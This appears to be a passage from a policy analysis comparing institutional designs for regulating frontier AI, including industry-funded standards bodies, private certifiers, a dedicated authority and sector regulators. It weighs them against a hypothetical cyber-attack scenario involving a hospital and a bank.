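Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, raises a related objection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He imagines an AI agent that commits 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law covers only uses, the police have to respond to each fraud, and the developer may face no consequences for a fault it could have fixed once. Ball is generally wary of government regulation, so his doubts about leaving everything to existing law carry some weight.

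In July 2026, the Australian government promised a set of Australian Standards for AI in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes the change as a move from voluntary standards to a mandatory framework. Ministers did not learn of the Medicare breach until September, so it helps to explain why they wanted a safety regulator but not why they gave up on voluntary standards.

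### A standards body that the industry pays for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises it. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

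Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Developers had reasons to welcome it. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had made significant changes at the government's request before releasing another model. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A standing body with published tests would at least let developers know in advance what they had to pass. It could also match AI companies' salaries and revise its tests without waiting for Congress.

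Three think-tank analysts, two at the Council on Foreign Relations and one at the Brookings Institution, consider this kind of AI standards body reasonable but worry about the details. One worry is industry funding, because credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms whose debt they rated, lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Another is that early access to every leading company's models would make the body a prime target for spies. The analysts would keep industry money entirely out of writing the safety specifications and let companies pay for shared testing tools instead.

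FINRA's history suggests another weakness. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had received warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud years earlier but had held back, partly because they doubted that his bank's certificates of deposit fell within their remit. An AI body whose remit began 30 days before release might likewise hold back over a model that a company was using only in-house.

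Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, raises a different objection, which applies to both a federal AI agency and a body under the SEC. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes from the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. Presidents can dismiss at will the officials who run these agencies. President Trump had just written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

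Gadinis proposes that an independent board write the standards and that auditors check whether each developer has met them. He points out that developers already have many of the internal processes. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But developers lack someone independent to check these processes. His model is accounting, whose professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973. The profession ran the committee until 2001, when it was restructured as a board with full-time members who had cut their ties with accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

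American accounting is a less encouraging precedent for private standards. The private US standards board loosened its rules on valuing banks' assets in April 2009, three weeks after members of Congress threatened to step in. Accounting firms reviewed one another until Enron collapsed, and in 2002 Congress handed the inspections to a new body under the SEC. Private standards can work well, but a body with public powers still had to inspect the auditors.

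The United States has begun to use auditors before settling the standards. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 3 December) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have little to check against for a month. Gadinis had made the same complaint about California, which registered its AI auditors in September without a written standard for them to apply.

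Ball would let several private certifiers compete. The government would authorise and oversee them, and developers could choose whether to seek certification. A developer that met a certifier's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. Ball fears that every profession AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and doctors, would lobby a single government regulator to slow the technology down. He also doubts that Congress would fund it properly. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips lacks the money and computer systems it needs, despite bipartisan support.

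If certifiers compete, a developer might choose the most lenient one. Ball's scheme includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a lax certifier's authority. But officials would have to know enough about frontier models to tell which certifiers were lax, so the government would still need many of the experts that private certification was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A frontier authority alongside sector regulators

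Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit that researches AI safety, favours a frontier authority to regulate models and sector regulators to oversee their uses. According to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, made a similar distinction in July 2026 between the everyday harms of wider AI use and frontier risks that could create new kinds of harm.

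Australia has much to do on everyday harms. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, lists the priorities that ministers announced that month, including a duty of care for digital services, further privacy reform, safety at work, unfair pricing based on surveillance, and rules for automated decisions by government. These all concern particular uses, and officials who already deal with consumers or workplaces are well placed to handle them. None of these measures would have helped with an agent that its developer was running privately.

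The case for combining a frontier authority with sector regulators is that each has knowledge the other lacks. A frontier authority can examine a few companies closely and learn what a model can do before anyone buys it. Sector regulators know how hospitals and banks work. A hospital would not have to explain itself to an AI agency that knew nothing about medicine, and the medicines regulator would not have to recruit people who could test a frontier model for deception.

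The EU already divides the work roughly like this. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities oversee most high-risk uses. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce the rules on models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a model that they think poses a systemic risk.

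The first steps were much gentler. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, on how developers could meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission promised not to treat signatories as rule-breakers in the first year if they were still putting the code into effect. It also issued guidelines on who counts as a developer. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A hospital that adjusts a model with its own records would use far less.

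In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's main rules on high-risk uses, because the technical standards were not ready, but left the rules on models on schedule. The delay is awkward for hospitals, but it suggests that a government can start by regulating models and add rules on uses later. A larger gap in the Act is that it mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Office may have little power over a system that a company uses only internally.

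### One model, a hospital, a bank and a criminal

Suppose that in January an American company finishes training a model that finds software flaws better than most professionals. Its engineers use it until April, when the company starts selling access to it through its servers. In May an Australian hospital uses it to search its network for weaknesses, and a bank uses it to check payment software. In June a criminal gets past the model's safeguards, uses it to break into a second hospital, locks the patient records and demands a ransom.

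From January to March, only the developer knows what the model can do. Australia's medicines and bank regulators have no power over it, because no patient or depositor is involved yet. The proposed American standards body would see the model in March at the earliest. Australia's planned regulator could act in January, provided the developer already operated in the country and the law covered its overseas laboratories. It could check whether the company was protecting the model's weights from theft, and have independent evaluators test the model. The powers announced so far are penalties for breaking the duties, so the regulator might be able to punish bad security but not halt the work. The British committee's power to stop work, or Sunstein's emergency orders, would fill that gap.

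The best chance to prevent the June crime is when the model is released in April. A standards body could measure the model's hacking ability and press for stronger safeguards, and once participation became compulsory, the developer would have to take part to put the model on the American market. A dedicated authority could require the developer to sell first to network defenders. Anthropic did this voluntarily in April 2026. According to Gadinis, it judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release, gave it to a small group of cyber-security partners, and widened access in July after the federal government approved.

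A hybrid could do more in April than a frontier authority or sector regulators could alone. The frontier authority could tell the bank regulator and the health agencies what kinds of flaw the model was good at finding, and those regulators could make banks and hospitals fix such flaws before the model went on general sale. Under the other designs, nobody would have a clear duty to pass on the warning.

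In May, the first hospital could harm its own patients, because a scan that does nothing to an office computer can make an old infusion pump restart. The medicines regulator has power over the pump's manufacturer, but an AI tool for testing networks is probably not a medical device, so the regulator would have little say over it. The state health department could ban scans near patients. Staff at a dedicated AI authority would understand the model but might not know which machines must never restart.

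The bank is more tightly regulated. APRA can order it to improve its controls, and the bank must report a serious security incident within 72 hours. APRA can also penalise a company by making it hold more capital. It made the health insurer Medibank hold an extra $250 million after hackers stole the records of about 9.7 million people in 2022. These powers do not cover the model's developer, so if the fault lies in the model, APRA can tell the bank to stop using it but cannot tell the developer to repair it.

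By June the police are responsible for pursuing the criminal, who may be beyond their reach. In January 2024, about fifteen months after the Medibank attack, Australia named and sanctioned a Russian man over the theft. Only the developer can cut off the criminal's account in minutes. A dedicated authority with the right powers could order it to do so and to fix the flaw in its safeguards, as could the frontier authority in a hybrid. Sector regulators could only ask it to take these steps. An American standards body could discipline the developer but would have no obligations to an Australian hospital. Under Ball's scheme, a certified developer would have some protection if the hospital sued.

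The second hospital had never used AI, so rules about how hospitals use it would not have helped. Under any of the designs, if the criminal had downloaded an open-weight model from a company with no business in Australia, no Australian regulator could have done anything about the model. The only useful protection would have been repairing the hospital's software sooner.

### How the designs compare

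| | Dedicated authority | Sector regulators | Industry-funded standards body | Frontier authority with sector regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks before any use | Covered, if the law reaches internal use | Not covered | Covered for up to 30 days before release | Covered, if the law reaches internal use |
| Expertise | Strong on models, weak on hospitals and banks | Strong on hospitals and banks, weak on models | Strong on models | Strong on both, if the bodies share findings |
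| Speed | Needs a new law, then could be quick | Can act now, mostly after harm | Can start voluntarily | Sector side can act now, model side needs a new law |
| Independence from politicians | Depends on the statute; weak in the US | Depends on each statute; weak in the US | Better, but its supervisor is political | Depends on the statute; weak in the US |
| Independence from companies | Good with public money or a levy | Varies | Weak unless others write the standards | Good with public money or a levy |
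| Cost to government | One team of testers | Testers in every regulator | Low | One team of testers and some liaison staff |
| Reach over foreign developers | Those that want the local market | Almost none | Strong over American companies | Those that want the local market |

Testing frontier AI developers would take few staff. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it once a year at five developers would take about 138 person-weeks, or three full-time jobs. If the regulators of medicines, banking, energy and communications each did this, they would need twelve people to do the same work four times. A government could afford that, but it would have trouble finding twelve qualified people, and the companies would soon tire of explaining themselves to four teams.

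A serious authority would still need much more money than the $29.8 million Australia has given its Institute, which is about $7.5 million a year. Accenture expects to invest at least US$200 million a year in evaluating Anthropic alone. The Institute could not afford tests on that scale, which is another reason for a levy on developers.

Independence is the one criterion on which the right answer clearly differs between countries. Australia's Parliament can forbid ministers to direct a regulator on individual decisions, as it did for gene technology. In the United States, Sunstein thinks Congress probably cannot protect an AI commission's members from dismissal. He suggests the president could publicly promise to remove them only for good cause, although nobody could enforce the promise. Congress could rely on a private standards body instead, but American courts limit how much final power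 such a body may have. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI standards body that needed to stop a dangerous model immediately would face the same obstacle, and the president could dismiss the official who had to approve its order.

Foreign developers are the biggest problem for Australia. Its rules would apply to companies that want to operate there, and a company could decide that a market of about 28 million people did not justify complying. According to So, Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and she wanted the country to attract the computing used for training. If Australia hosted that computing, the regulator could inspect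 it and withhold a licence. But Australia would also have a financial reason to keep the companies happy, which could give the regulator a second mission.

The EU has a much larger market, and it bases fines on companies' worldwide revenue. The United States is home to the companies themselves. When it blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models in June, any Australian hospital that depended on them would have lost access because of an American decision. American oversight reaches furthest, but other countries cannot count on it to protect their interests. The Council on Foreign Relations analysts expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

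### What rests on evidence and what on analogy

For Australia, Britain and the EU, a frontier authority working with sector regulators looks best. This judgement is firmest on coverage, because that part rests on the text of the laws. A medicines regulator, however skilled its staff, has no power over a model that nobody has put to medical use. The gap matters in practice, since the Medicare breach involved harm from a model that its developer was running internally.

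There is also decent evidence for keeping sector regulators in charge of how AI is used. APRA had reviewed AI risks and threatened enforcement months before the government proposed a new authority, and its penalty on Medibank shows that it will act against a large firm. Neither example proves that APRA could cope with a much more capable model, but they do show that a new authority that took over its work would discard something useful.

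The evidence that regulators need a legal right to see models comes from voluntary arrangements, in which developers can limit what evaluators see and therefore what they can report. OpenAI reportedly narrowed Apollo Research's project a few weeks after announcing it. This example covers one company's dealings with one evaluator, but every developer has the same incentive to limit access.

Judgements about how each body would behave are much weaker, because hardly any of these bodies has a record. The fear that an industry-funded standards body would go easy on its funders comes from experience with credit rating agencies and accountants. FINRA is a closer match, but there are thousands of stockbrokers, and it can expel one without much disruption. Expelling one of five frontier developers would upset its customers, its investors and probably the government, so the comparison with FINRA overstates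 how well an AI standards body would discipline its members.

Hopes for a dedicated authority also rest on analogy. Gene technology shows that a specialist regulator can keep to its deadlines and remit for more than twenty years, but that regulator has never overseen a company as rich as Google or a product that changed every few months. The EU's AI Office is the closest to a direct test. It has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and its first order to a developer to change or withdraw a model will be better evidence than comparisons with the regulation of crops or stockbrokers.

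The United States is a harder case. A federal authority would have the widest legal reach of any regulator but, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the least protection from a president who wanted a model released or a rival company punished. Gadinis's standards board would be better protected, and it could begin with the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire. It would still need a law making its standards compulsory, because the companies' accord is voluntary and any of them could drop out if an audit went badly. Congress could also let states such as California and Illinois keep enforcing their own rules, so that some oversight would continue if a president dismissed the federal officials.
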